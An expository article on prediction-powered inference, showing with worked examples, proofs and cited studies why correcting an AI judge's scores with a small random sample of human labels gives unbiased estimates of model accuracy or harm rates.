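# Why prediction-powered inference stays unbiased when an AI judge's errors track what is being measured

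## Averaging many AI verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements to estimate an average or another summary of a population. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, presented it as a tool for the sciences, with examples from proteomics, astronomy and ecology. People who evaluate AI systems have the same mix of data. They want to know how often a language model answers correctly or gives a harmful reply, but human graders are slow and expensive, so they have a second language model, called an AI judge, grade most of the items and ask humans to grade a small share. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study PPI in this setting and explain that the human grades alone give a noisy estimate,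 while the judge's grades alone give a biased one.

The PPI estimate is correct on average, whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the human-graded items are drawn at random from the items being evaluated. One worked example can introduce most of the terms needed to check this.

### The task and its terms

A developer has a model's answers to 10,000 exam questions. An AI judge has scored all of them, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and human experts have scored 300. The developer wants the share of the 10,000 that the experts would mark correct if they had time to grade every one. Suppose that this share is 0.70, which the developer does not know. (The figures in this example are hypothetical.)

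For each answer, f is the judge's score and Y is the experts' score, called the human label. The judge error is e = f − Y, which is +1 when the judge passes an answer the experts fail, −1 when the judge fails an answer the experts pass, and 0 when they agree. The quantity to estimate is the average human label, here 0.70. The method treats human labels as the truth, so it can't detect the experts' own grading mistakes.

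The target population is the full set or distribution of items whose average the developer wants, which here is the 10,000 answers. It could also be every answer the model would give to questions of this kind. The 10,000 would then be a sample, and the noise calculation would change slightly.

Under simple random sampling, every set of 300 answers is equally likely to be the set that the experts grade. Each answer therefore has a labelling probability, π, of 300/10,000 = 0.03. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method for social scientists with almost the same case, in which an expert annotates 100 of 10,000 documents at random, so π = 0.01.

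Expectation, bias and variance describe how an estimate behaves over repeated random draws. Suppose the human labels for a population of four answers are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the true average is 0.75, and an expert grades two of the answers at random. Of the six possible pairs, three average 1 and three average 0.5. The expectation of the estimate is its average over these six equally likely draws, which is 0.75. The bias is the expectation minus the truth, which is zero, so the estimate is unbiased even though no single draw gives 0.75. The variance is the average squared distance from the expectation, here 0.25² = 0.0625, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.25. *Math 408, Lecture 12* (Zuev, 2013) states the general theorem that, under simple random sampling, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average of a population of any size.

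### What each average gets wrong

The human-only average, the mean of the 300 human labels with the judge ignored, has this property. It centres on 0.70 over repeated draws, though any one draw may miss. A single 0/1 label has variance 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so the mean of 300 labels has variance of about 0.21/300 = 0.0007 and a standard deviation of about 0.026. A 95% confidence interval (a range built so that it contains the truth in 95% of draws) therefore reaches roughly five percentage points either way. Suppose that a new version of the model is right 73% of the time instead of 70%. Even if both estimates were exactly right, the intervals would run from about 65% to 75% and from about 68% to 78%, which is too much overlap to show that the new version is better. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) starts from the problem that small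 human-labelled sets give intervals too wide to separate a real improvement from noise. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about 1,200 labels instead of 300.

The raw judge average, the mean of the judge's scores with no correction, has little or no sampling noise but is biased. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the answers the experts would pass and 40% of the answers they would fail. It then passes 6,650 of the 7,000 correct answers and 1,200 of the 3,000 incorrect ones, so the raw judge average is 7,850/10,000 = 0.785. This number has no sampling noise if the 10,000 answers are the whole target population, and a standard deviation of about 0.004 if they are a sample from something larger. In both cases it is too high by 0.085, because the correct value is 0.7.

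That 0.085 is exactly the mean judge error. Since f = Y + e on every item, the average of f is the average of Y plus the average of e, which here is (1,200 − 350)/10,000. This identity holds for any judge and any number of items. Scoring a million answers from the same source would narrow the interval around 0.785 without moving its centre. Epidemiologists use the same distinction to separate systematic from random error. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines systematic error as the part that would remain in an infinitely large study, while random error shrinks as the study grows.

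Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the fraction of answers a judge passes estimates the judge's pass rate, which is a different quantity from the model's accuracy. The two can be equal even with an imperfect judge if its wrong passes and wrong failures balance, so his statement that they agree only when the judge is perfect is a little too strong. If the judge had wrongly passed 350 incorrect answers instead of 1,200, they would have offset the 350 correct answers it failed, and the raw judge average would have been 0.70 by luck. Nobody could know this without human labels, and with the same error rates, the errors would stop balancing as soon as the model's accuracy changed.

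Mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is one way to compare a precise but biased estimate with a less precise but unbiased one. For the raw judge average it is about 0.085² = 0.0072, roughly ten times the 0.0007 of the human-only average. A random sample of only 29 human labels would do as well as the 10,000 verdicts. The comparison depends on the judge: with a mean judge error of 0.01, the raw judge average would have a much lower mean squared error than the human-only average.

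Large surveys can have the same problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. The largest, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, with a margin of error too small to see on a plot. A panel of about 1,000 people per wave stayed close to the official figure. They calculated that the large survey was at one point about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Its error came mostly from who answered, whereas an AI judge misreads items that are all present, but in both cases a larger sample shrinks the margin of error without reducing the bias.

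### Errors that go with the thing measured

Averaging many readings from an instrument such as a kitchen scale removes the measurement errors, because they are as often positive as negative and have nothing to do with the true weight. Statisticians call this kind of error classical.

The errors of an imperfect pass/fail judge always depend on the human label to some degree, so they cannot be classical. When the label is 0, the judge can only be right or too high, and when the label is 1, it can only be right or too low. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) shows that for any yes/no variable, the expected error is at least zero when the truth is 0 and at most zero when the truth is 1, so it depends on the truth unless there is no error. In the example, the mean judge error is +0.40 on incorrect answers and −0.05 on correct ones, and the correlation between e and Y is about −0.54.

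The bias therefore changes when the model's true accuracy changes. Suppose the developer improves the model from 0.70 to 0.80, and the judge still passes the same share of correct answers and the same share of incorrect ones. The raw judge average rises from 0.785 to 0.84, which is 5.5 points instead of 10, because the improved model gives the judge fewer incorrect answers to pass by mistake. Subtracting last month's bias of 0.085 from this month's average would also give the wrong number, 0.755 instead of 0.80.

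The judge's errors can also depend on a feature of the item as well as its label. Suppose half of the 10,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The judge fails 5% of correct answers in both halves, but it passes 10% of incorrect answers to easy questions and 47.5% of incorrect answers to hard ones, perhaps because a wrong proof is harder to spot than a wrong date.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
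|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Average human label | 0.880 | 0.520 | 0.700 |
| Raw judge average | 0.848 | 0.722 | 0.785 |
| Mean judge error | −0.032 | +0.202 | +0.085 |

The judge scores slightly too low on easy questions and far too high on hard ones. The mean error of 0.085 is specific to this judge and this mixture of questions; with 80% hard questions, the same judge's mean error would be about 0.155. Length, subject and harmfulness could also affect the judge's error, as difficulty does here. *Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research* describes a similar division of error in food surveys, where part of a respondent's error varies with how much the person really eats and another part with the person's own characteristics.

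Finally, errors can depend on who wrote the answer. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from either model, but it passes 40% of the first model's incorrect answers and only 20% of the second's, maybe because the first writes more fluently when it is wrong. The raw judge averages are 0.785 and 0.725, so the first model appears six points better even though the two are equally accurate. This dependence is the most harmful kind for ranking models, because an error common to both would at least partly cancel in the difference.

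Hiding the author's name from a judge does not stop the judge's error rate from depending on the author. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study judges that grade agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions and tool calls. Such a judge reads the record of what the agent did. Some agents leave longer records or make more tool calls, so if the judge's error rate varies with those features, it will also vary between agents. Much of the apparent dependence on the author may therefore be dependence on features of the item. A judge could also respond to the author directly, for instance by favouring text that resembles its own. Two answers by different authors would then get different error rates even if they had the same label and the same recorded features.

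### Why more verdicts do not help

Ameur and colleagues show that taking the majority of several verdicts per item does not always make an AI judge more accurate. If repeated calls to the judge are independent given the item and its label, a majority vote raises accuracy on the kinds of items where a single call is right more than half the time, and lowers it where a single call is right less than half the time. For example, if a single call is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time.

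Using different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the truth. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which is about how many independent judges would carry the same information as k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391 that is 2.18, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 in a different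 panel of ten judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The amount of overlap therefore varies with the judges and the task. Correlation between judges is separate from the correlation of one judge's errors with the truth, and a panel can have both.

High accuracy offers little protection either. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 84.5% of answers, which many evaluators would find acceptable. Egami and colleagues simulated machine labels that were 90% accurate and found that nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, although they were estimating a regression coefficient rather than a simple average.

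The 300 human labels are too few to show how the judge's error rate varies with difficulty, length, subject and author. The judge got 1,550 answers wrong in the full set, and the experts will find only about 46 of those errors in a random sample of 300 answers. Ameur and colleagues give a sense of how many labels would be needed. They sorted agent records into 48 cells by length, task family and tool use, and estimated the judge's error rates in a cell only if it had at least five human-labelled successes and five failures. With 600 labels, the qualifying cells covered an average of 21% of the records under evaluation. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%.

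PPI uses the 300 labels only to estimate the judge's average error, which it subtracts from the raw judge average. It isn't obvious that one subtraction can correct errors that vary by label, item and author, when there are too few labels to show where those errors fall.

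## Why subtracting the average judge error removes the bias

Subtracting a single number, the judge's mean error, is enough because the developer wants only an average. A random sample of 300 answers gives an unbiased estimate of that number, no matter how the errors are distributed across the answers.

### The estimate

For N items that the judge has scored and n items that humans have also labelled, the PPI estimate is

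PPI estimate = (average of f over all N items) − (average of e over the n labelled items).

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the average judge error the rectifier. Computing it exactly would require a human label on every item, so the developer estimates it from the labelled items.

Suppose the experts pass 213 of the 300 answers they grade, and the judge passes 240 of them. The judge passes 38 answers that the experts fail and fails 11 that they pass, so its errors add up to 38 − 11 = 27. The estimated rectifier is 27/300 = 0.09, and the PPI estimate is 0.785 − 0.09 = 0.695. The true value is 0.70. The estimate is 0.005 too low because the estimated rectifier is 0.005 too high, which is the only source of error if the judge has scored the whole target population.

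### Proof for a fixed set of items

We treat the 10,000 answers as fixed, along with their judge scores, their human labels (most of which nobody has seen) and the resulting errors. The only randomness is in which n of the N answers the experts grade.

1. Since f = Y + e on every item, the average of Y over all N items is the average of f minus the average of e.
2. The developer has every judge score and so knows the average of f exactly.
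3. The average of e is the ordinary average of N fixed numbers. Let S be 1 for an item that the experts grade and 0 for the rest, so that the labelled average is the sum of S × e over all N items, divided by n. Over repeated draws S averages n/N, the labelling probability, for every item. The expectation of the labelled average is therefore (1/n) × (n/N) × (sum of all e), which is the sum of all e divided by N, or the true average error.
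4. The expectation of the PPI estimate is the average of f minus the average of e, and by step 1 this is the average of Y.

No step depends on what e correlates with. Step 3 treats the errors as a list of N numbers, and their sum stays the same whether the list is sorted by the label, difficulty, length or author of each answer. If all the wrong passes fell on harmful replies, the average error would be the same as if that number of wrong passes were spread across all replies, and a uniform random sample would estimate it without bias in either case. The correlation that can cause bias is between an item's error and its chance of getting a human label. Uniform sampling makes that correlation zero by giving every item the same chance. A later section covers non-uniform samples.

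The same estimate can be written in another way, which I find makes the result less surprising:

PPI estimate = (human-only average) + (average of f over all items − average of f over the labelled items).

In the example this is 0.71 + (0.785 − 0.80) = 0.695. The human-only average is already unbiased, and adding the bracket keeps it unbiased. The bracket is the judge's pass rate on the full set minus its pass rate on a random part of that set, so its expected value is zero however bad the judge is. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that such a bracket is a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that is added to an estimate to cancel some of its noise. Here the judge passed 80% of the labelled answers but only 78.5% of all answers, which suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly too many good answers, and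 the bracket lowers the human-only average to correct for this.

### Four answers and all six samples

Suppose a population of four items has human labels Y of 0, 0, 1, 1 and judge scores of 0, 0, 0, 1. The judge makes one mistake, failing the third item when the human passes it. The true average is 0.5, but the judge's average is 0.25. The errors e, each the judge's score minus the human label, are 0, 0, −1, 0. Because the only error falls on an item the human passes, e and Y are correlated, at about −0.58. A human grades two of the four items, chosen at random.

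| Items labelled | Human-only average | Average judge error | PPI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average of the six | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

If the sample leaves out the third item, the developer sees no error, subtracts nothing and reports 0.25. If the sample includes it, one of the two labels reveals an error, so the error rate in the sample is one half, twice the real rate, and the estimate is 0.75. Each case occurs in three of the six possible samples, so the estimates average 0.5, although each one is wrong by 0.25.

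The estimate stays unbiased even with a much worse judge. Suppose the labels are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the scores are 1, 1, 1, 0, so that the judge is wrong on every item and its error has a correlation of −1 with the label. The raw judge average is 0.75, and the truth is 0.25. Three of the six samples leave out the fourth item, so they show an average error of 1 and give an estimate of −0.25. The other three show an average error of 0 and give 0.75. The six estimates average 0.25, which matches the truth, but half of them are negative, which is impossible for a share. Reporting the negative estimates as zero would bring each of them closer to the truth but introduce a bias, because the six estimates would then average 0.375.

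Some versions of PPI average the judge's scores over only the unlabelled items. Song and colleagues explain that this does not change the bias when the labelled items are drawn at random. The remaining items are then also a random draw, so their average score centres on the average for the full set. For the first judge above, the six estimates become 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, which still average 0.5. They are more spread out only because half of this tiny population is labelled. With 300 labels out of 10,000, the two versions would give almost the same estimates.

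### Proof for independent draws

The target population may instead be every answer the model would give to questions of this kind. Angelopoulos and colleagues set up their method for this case, assuming that the labelled items and a separate, larger set of unlabelled items are all independent draws from one distribution. The target is E[Y], the expected human label of a new item from that distribution. The estimate is the average of f over the unlabelled set minus the average of e over the labelled set.

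The average of f over the unlabelled set has expectation E[f]. The average of e over the labelled set has expectation E[f − Y]. So the expectation of the estimate is

E[f] − E[f − Y] = E[f] − E[f] + E[Y] = E[Y].

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives the same one-line argument and notes that it holds even when the predictor is biased (E[f] ≠ E[Y]).

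The proof relies on linearity of expectation, the rule that the expectation of a sum or difference is the sum or difference of the expectations. This rule holds even when the variables are dependent. For example, the top and bottom faces of a die always add up to 7, so each determines the other, but each still has an expectation of 3.5 and the expectation of their sum is 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. In the same way, E[f − Y] equals E[f] − E[Y] however strongly the judge's score, the human label and the judge's error depend on one another. Independence would matter for the expectation of a product of e and Y, but the proof contains no such product. The variance does, so correlated errors can still affect precision.

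The estimate is unbiased even if its two averages are dependent. This is useful because in practice the labelled answers are usually a subset of the answers the judge has scored, which makes the averages dependent. Angelopoulos and colleagues use independence to calculate the width of the confidence interval, but not its centre, because the variances of independent averages add.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares the two versions. With a fixed set, the target is the average over exactly those N items, and the only randomness comes from choosing which items to label. With independent draws, the target is a feature of the distribution, and the items themselves are also random. The formula for the estimate is the same in both, but the confidence interval covers a different target, so a developer should decide whether a report is about these 10,000 answers or about the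 model's answers in general. Mozer judges the difference between the variance formulas to be negligible in practice when there are hundreds of labels and thousands of items or more.

Chen and colleagues state that PPI is exactly unbiased with AI judges that give pass/fail verdicts, whatever the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled sets. In principle this holds even with a single human label, although the estimate would then be nearly useless. They also show that PPI stays unbiased if one multiplies the judge's scores by any fixed number chosen without looking at the labels, which later allows a tuning weight.

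The estimate is correct on average even with very few labels, but the standard 95% interval around it may then contain the truth less than 95% of the time. That interval uses the normal approximation, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove its coverage only in the limit of large samples. They also give intervals that are valid at any sample size.

Small changes to the formula can also replace exact unbiasedness with a guarantee that holds only for large samples. Wei and Zhu apply PPI to national surveys in which each respondent carries a weight, and they divide by the sum of the weights in the sample. That sum varies from draw to draw, and the expectation of a ratio generally doesn't equal the ratio of the expectations. They therefore claim only that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the truth as the samples grow. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical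 production with Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many survey estimators that use a model's predictions are consistent without being exactly unbiased, though statisticians have proposed exactly unbiased versions since the 1950s. A developer who samples items for labeling with equal probability and chooses the judge in advance doesn't have this problem.

### The judge has to stay fixed

Both proofs assume the judge is fixed before anyone draws the labelled items. In the first proof, an item has the same e whether or not the experts grade it. In the second, the judge is a rule that does not depend on the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues state this assumption, which is easy to violate when the judge is a language model.

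Suppose the developer puts the 300 graded answers into the judge's prompt as examples and then has it score all 10,000. If the judge reproduces those grades, its error on the 300 is zero, so the estimated rectifier is also zero and the developer subtracts nothing. If the judge is no better than before on the other 9,700, the estimate centres on about 0.782, and nearly all of the original bias remains. Most cases are milder. For example, a developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 300 labels will see errors on those 300 that are somewhat too small. Song and colleagues call this reuse of labels double-dipping. In their analysis of a housing-price dataset, it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value too rarely.

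The simplest remedy is to develop the judge on one batch of labels and estimate the rectifier on another. If labels are too scarce for that, cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, splits them into several parts. For each part, it trains the judge on all the others and measures the judge's errors on the part left out.

Mozer describes another way for the judge to change. Providers often update their models without notice, so one version may score the labelled answers and a later version the rest. The errors measured on the labelled answers then come from a different judge than the one that scored the rest. To avoid this, the developer can score all the answers in one run and use the same stored scores in both averages. The judge can still be partly random, because the proof applies to whichever verdicts were stored.

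### Methods that model the judge's errors instead

PPI measures the average error without explaining it. An alternative is to learn how scores relate to labels and use that relationship to correct each score. Wang, McCormick and Leek proposed one such method, post-prediction inference, in 2020. It fits a "relationship model" of the true outcome given the prediction on the labelled data, uses this model to correct the predictions on the unlabelled data, and then runs the intended analysis on the corrected predictions.

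*Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2024) compares this older method with PPI for estimating regression slopes, which measure how much the outcome changes with some feature of the items. As the data grow, the PPI estimate approaches the slope of f plus the slope of Y minus the slope of f, which leaves the slope of Y, by the same cancellation as in the proof for an average. The estimate from one version of the older method approaches the slope of f multiplied by a constant, the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. In general, this product is not the slope of Y.

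In the earlier example, the true accuracy is 0.880 on easy questions and 0.520 on hard ones, a change of −0.36. The raw judge averages are 0.848 and 0.722, a change of only −0.126. In the whole population, the experts pass about 85% of the answers the judge passes and 16% of those it fails, so the constant in the relationship model is about 0.68. Multiplying the judge's change by this constant gives about −0.09, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The relationship model fails here because it assumes a pass from the judge means the same thing on easy and hard questions. PPI instead subtracts the change in the average error, which is 0.202 − (−0.032) = 0.234, and recovers the true change of −0.126 − 0.234 = −0.36.

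The relationship model would not have biased the plain average over all questions. Translating the verdicts at 85% and 16% recovers 0.70, because a model fitted to a random sample with a free intercept gets the overall level right. The model fails when the developer asks about a group or trend within the population and the judge's errors vary with that group or trend.

Motwani and Witten then checked the algebra with simulations modelled on those of the 2020 paper. They trained three prediction models on 300 observations each and held them fixed. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew new data, with one labelled observation for every ten unlabelled ones, and estimated a slope whose true value was either 0 or 1. PPI kept its false-positive rate and coverage at the intended levels for all three models, as did an analysis of the labelled data alone. Three variants of the method of Wang and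 colleagues failed to do so, as did treating the predictions as real outcomes. These four approaches did worse as the samples grew, because their intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

They also repeated the original simulation exactly, training a new prediction model each time. With 300 labelled and 300 unlabelled observations, Wang and colleagues' method seemed to control false positives, as originally reported. It failed to control them at other sample sizes, which the original simulation had not tested.

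Every method, including the naive one, worked in one case, when the prediction model equalled the true regression function, meaning that it gave the exact average outcome for items with any given features. An evaluator cannot know that an AI judge meets this condition, and the example judge clearly does not. The simulations cover only linear regression on artificial data, but they agree with the algebra, which holds for any prediction model. Two of the three researchers who developed the 2020 method seem to accept the criticism. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), a review they co-wrote, reports it as a limit of the original procedure and points to a later extension with weaker assumptions.

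### Where the formula comes from

Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published this formula in 1976, long before it was called prediction-powered inference (PPI). They called it the difference estimator and used it for surveys in which a statistician has some information about everyone in a population but can interview only a sample. A model predicts each person's answer from data such as census records. The statistician averages the predictions over the whole population, then adds the average of answer minus prediction among the people interviewed. Mozer shows that the result is identical, term by term, to the PPI estimate of an average. Survey statisticians call the approach model-assisted because the model can make the estimate more precise, but the estimate's validity depends on the random sample.

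Mozer complains that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this. That may be true of much of the later work, but the 2023 paper says its estimate of an average is the difference estimator and cites the 1976 article.

Researchers studying missing data arrived at the same formula in the 1990s. In missing-data terms, every answer has a human label, but most of the labels are missing. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed a method now known as augmented inverse-probability weighting. It starts with a prediction for every item and, for each item with a known outcome, adds a correction divided by the probability that the outcome would be known. In the notation used here, it averages f − (S/π) × e over all N items. If π is n/N for every item, this equals the average prediction minus the average labelled error, which is the PPI estimate. Song and colleagues derive this correspondence and note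 that the estimate is unbiased for any prediction model when the labels are missing completely at random.

This literature also explains why the quality of the judge does not affect the bias. When patients drop out of a study, nobody knows π, so the analyst has to model both the outcome and the chance of dropping out. The weighted estimate is then consistent if either model is right, a property called double robustness. A developer who uses a random number generator to pick the answers for human grading knows π exactly, so the model of which answers get graded is right by construction. The judge serves as the outcome model, and its errors do not bias the estimate, however large they are.

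In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues mainly made the correction more general. Survey statisticians had mostly estimated averages and totals, typically with simple models of structured records. PPI can use any machine-learning system as a black box, including one that reads text or images, and it extends the correction to medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients, and any quantity that minimises an average convex loss. To estimate a median, the method takes each candidate value, finds the share of predictions below it, and corrects that share by the average discrepancy in the labelled data. It keeps the candidates whose corrected share is statistically compatible with one half. The paper also covers some known differences between the labelled and unlabelled populations, and was released with software.

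In their 2023 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data where the true answer was known. In one test, they estimated the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms from images that volunteers had already classified. In each of 100 trials, they kept a random sample of the human labels, hid the rest, and used a computer-vision model to predict the hidden ones. The intervals from the uncorrected predictions missed the true fraction. The PPI intervals contained it at the intended rate and were much narrower than those from the human labels alone.

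## Errors that depend on difficulty or harmfulness

AI judges grade much less reliably on questions they cannot answer themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers by six language models to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance, and had human experts mark each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the answers, and the researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.61 and 0.13. When the prompt included an expert-written reference answer, kappa on the missed questions rose to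 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for Llama.

Those models date from 2024, but a much stronger judge has the same problem when the questions are hard enough. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many of the questions ask for a statistic, such as a median, over a large number of published devices. The researchers computed the answer key from a database of 45,441 device records, not from human grading. When the judge was given the key, its verdicts were right on 99.4% of answers. Without it, the judge passed 11.1% of the wrong answers and failed 30.7% of the right ones, and its verdicts on questions about trends or comparisons between materials were no better than chance.

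*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why this happens. A judge without an answer key solves the question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. Suppose there are k possible answers, and the judge is right with probability c and otherwise picks one of the k − 1 wrong answers at random. It then passes a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With four possible answers, a judge that is right 90% of the time passes 90% of correct answers and about 3% of wrong ones. A judge that is right 40% of the time passes 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Such a judge is mostly too harsh on hard questions, where it is more likely to reject a correct answer than to pass a wrong one.

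Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found something close to this with 15 models on 12 benchmarks. The judges rejected correct answers more often as the questions got harder, but how often they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the opposite tendency in the grading of students' maths solutions. In the examples it examines closely, the AI judge gave too many points to work that looked plausible or reached the right final answer, sometimes after identifying the student's main mistake. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way a judge will err on hard items.

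Difficulty changes the judge's average error even if its error rates on right and wrong answers stay the same. A judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and never fails a right one has an average error of 0.03 on easy questions, where 10% of the answers are wrong, and 0.18 on hard questions, where 60% are.

### Correcting the average over easy and hard items

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers, 70% to easy questions and 30% to hard ones. Human graders would pass 90% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard ones. The judge wrongly passes 3% of all easy answers and wrongly fails 2%. It wrongly passes 35% of all hard answers and wrongly fails 5%.

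| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Average human label | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Wrong passes | 210 | 1,050 | 1,260 |
| Wrong failures | 140 | 150 | 290 |
| Mean judge error | +0.01 | +0.30 | +0.097 |
| Raw judge average | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.847 |

If humans grade a random 300 of these answers, the sample contains 90 hard ones on average, because 30% of all the answers are hard. The judge's errors on the hard answers add up to 90 × 0.30 = 27 on average, and its errors on the 210 easy answers add up to 210 × 0.01 = 2.1. The expected rectifier is 29.1/300 = 0.097, and the PPI estimate centres on 0.847 − 0.097 = 0.75.

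The number of hard answers in a sample typically differs from the average by about eight. With 98 hard answers and the usual error rates in each group, the estimated rectifier would be about 0.105 and the estimate 0.742. With 82, they would be about 0.089 and 0.758. These differences average out over repeated samples, so they add noise to the estimate but no bias.

The table splits the answers only to show where the errors come from. The developer doesn't need to know which answers are hard, because a random sample contains every group in its true proportion on average, including groups nobody has thought of. This helps because difficulty has no single definition. Zhou and colleagues scored a question's difficulty by how often a set of models solved it, whereas the split Krumdick and colleagues used depends on the judge, since a question that is too hard for one judge may be easy for another.

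The method also works when the judge is too harsh. Suppose it wrongly fails 20% of the hard answers and wrongly passes 5%, while its errors on easy answers stay the same. The mean error on hard answers is −0.15, so the overall mean error is 0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.038. The raw judge average is 0.712, and subtracting −0.038 gives 0.75 again.

Large errors in both directions may also nearly cancel, leaving almost nothing to subtract. When Han and colleagues gave their judge retrieved passages from the literature instead of the answer key, it passed 8.9% of the wrong answers and failed 33.2% of the right ones. Its verdicts still gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, against a true 20.4%, so the expected rectifier is only about 0.004.

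### Missed harm and false alarms

In a safety evaluation, Y is usually 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. A missed harmful reply is then an error of −1, and a false alarm is an error of +1.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, using the majority label from three human annotators as the truth. One judge, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful replies, while the other three missed between 2% and 12%. All four wrongly flagged 10% to 22% of the harmless replies. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the replies in the style of a story. Human annotators gave the rewritten replies the same labels as before, but ShieldGemma now missed 70% of the harmful ones, and the HarmBench judge missed 36%, up from 12%. With only 50 replies of each kind, one verdict changes a rate by two percentage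 points, so the smaller differences between judges mean little.

The net error can go in either direction. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 of the judge's verdicts and found 26 missed harmful responses and 10 false alarms, so the judge's count of harmful responses was too low by 16, or about six percentage points. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, calculated over all 270 responses. Its reported precision implies that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

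*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found the opposite in a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. Of 855 responses written with memory, the judge flagged 287 as unsafe and a human annotator flagged 177. The judge raised 112 false alarms and missed only two unsafe responses. Without memory, the judge flagged 114 responses and the human flagged 83. Memory therefore raised the unsafe rate by 20 percentage points according to the judge's labels, but by 11 according to the human's. *SARSteer* (2025) found 43 false alarms and three misses in 500 replies, and suggests that one cause is the judge reacting to topics that sound harmful even when the reply is safe.

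These papers treat the judge's rates as lower or upper bounds on the true rate, depending on which kind of error was more common. A corrected rate is more informative, and an evaluator can calculate it by subtracting the judge's average error if the human labels come from a random sample.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the judge misses half of the harmful ones and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. It flags 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful conversations and 196 of the 98,000 harmless ones, so the raw judge average is 1,196/100,000, or about 0.012. The judge's labels match the human labels on 98.8% of conversations, but the raw judge average is 40% below the true rate of harm. This false-alarm rate is far lower than the rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, but the replies in that study came from a benchmark of attempts to elicit harmful content, where harmless replies are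 probably easier to mistake for harmful ones. If the judge flagged 10% of harmless conversations in ordinary use, the raw judge average would be about 0.108, more than five times the true rate.

In this example the error depends on the measured label itself, averaging −0.5 on harmful conversations and +0.002 on harmless ones. A developer could try to sort questions by difficulty in advance, but can't sort conversations by human label until humans have labelled them. PPI doesn't require any such sorting. The mean error over all conversations is (196 − 1,000)/100,000 = −0.00804, and a random sample estimates it without bias. PPI subtracts this error from the judge's average of 0.01196, so its estimate centres on 0.01196 + 0.00804 = 0.020. A sample of 300 would contain only about six harmful conversations, so a single estimate would be noisy, which a later section covers.

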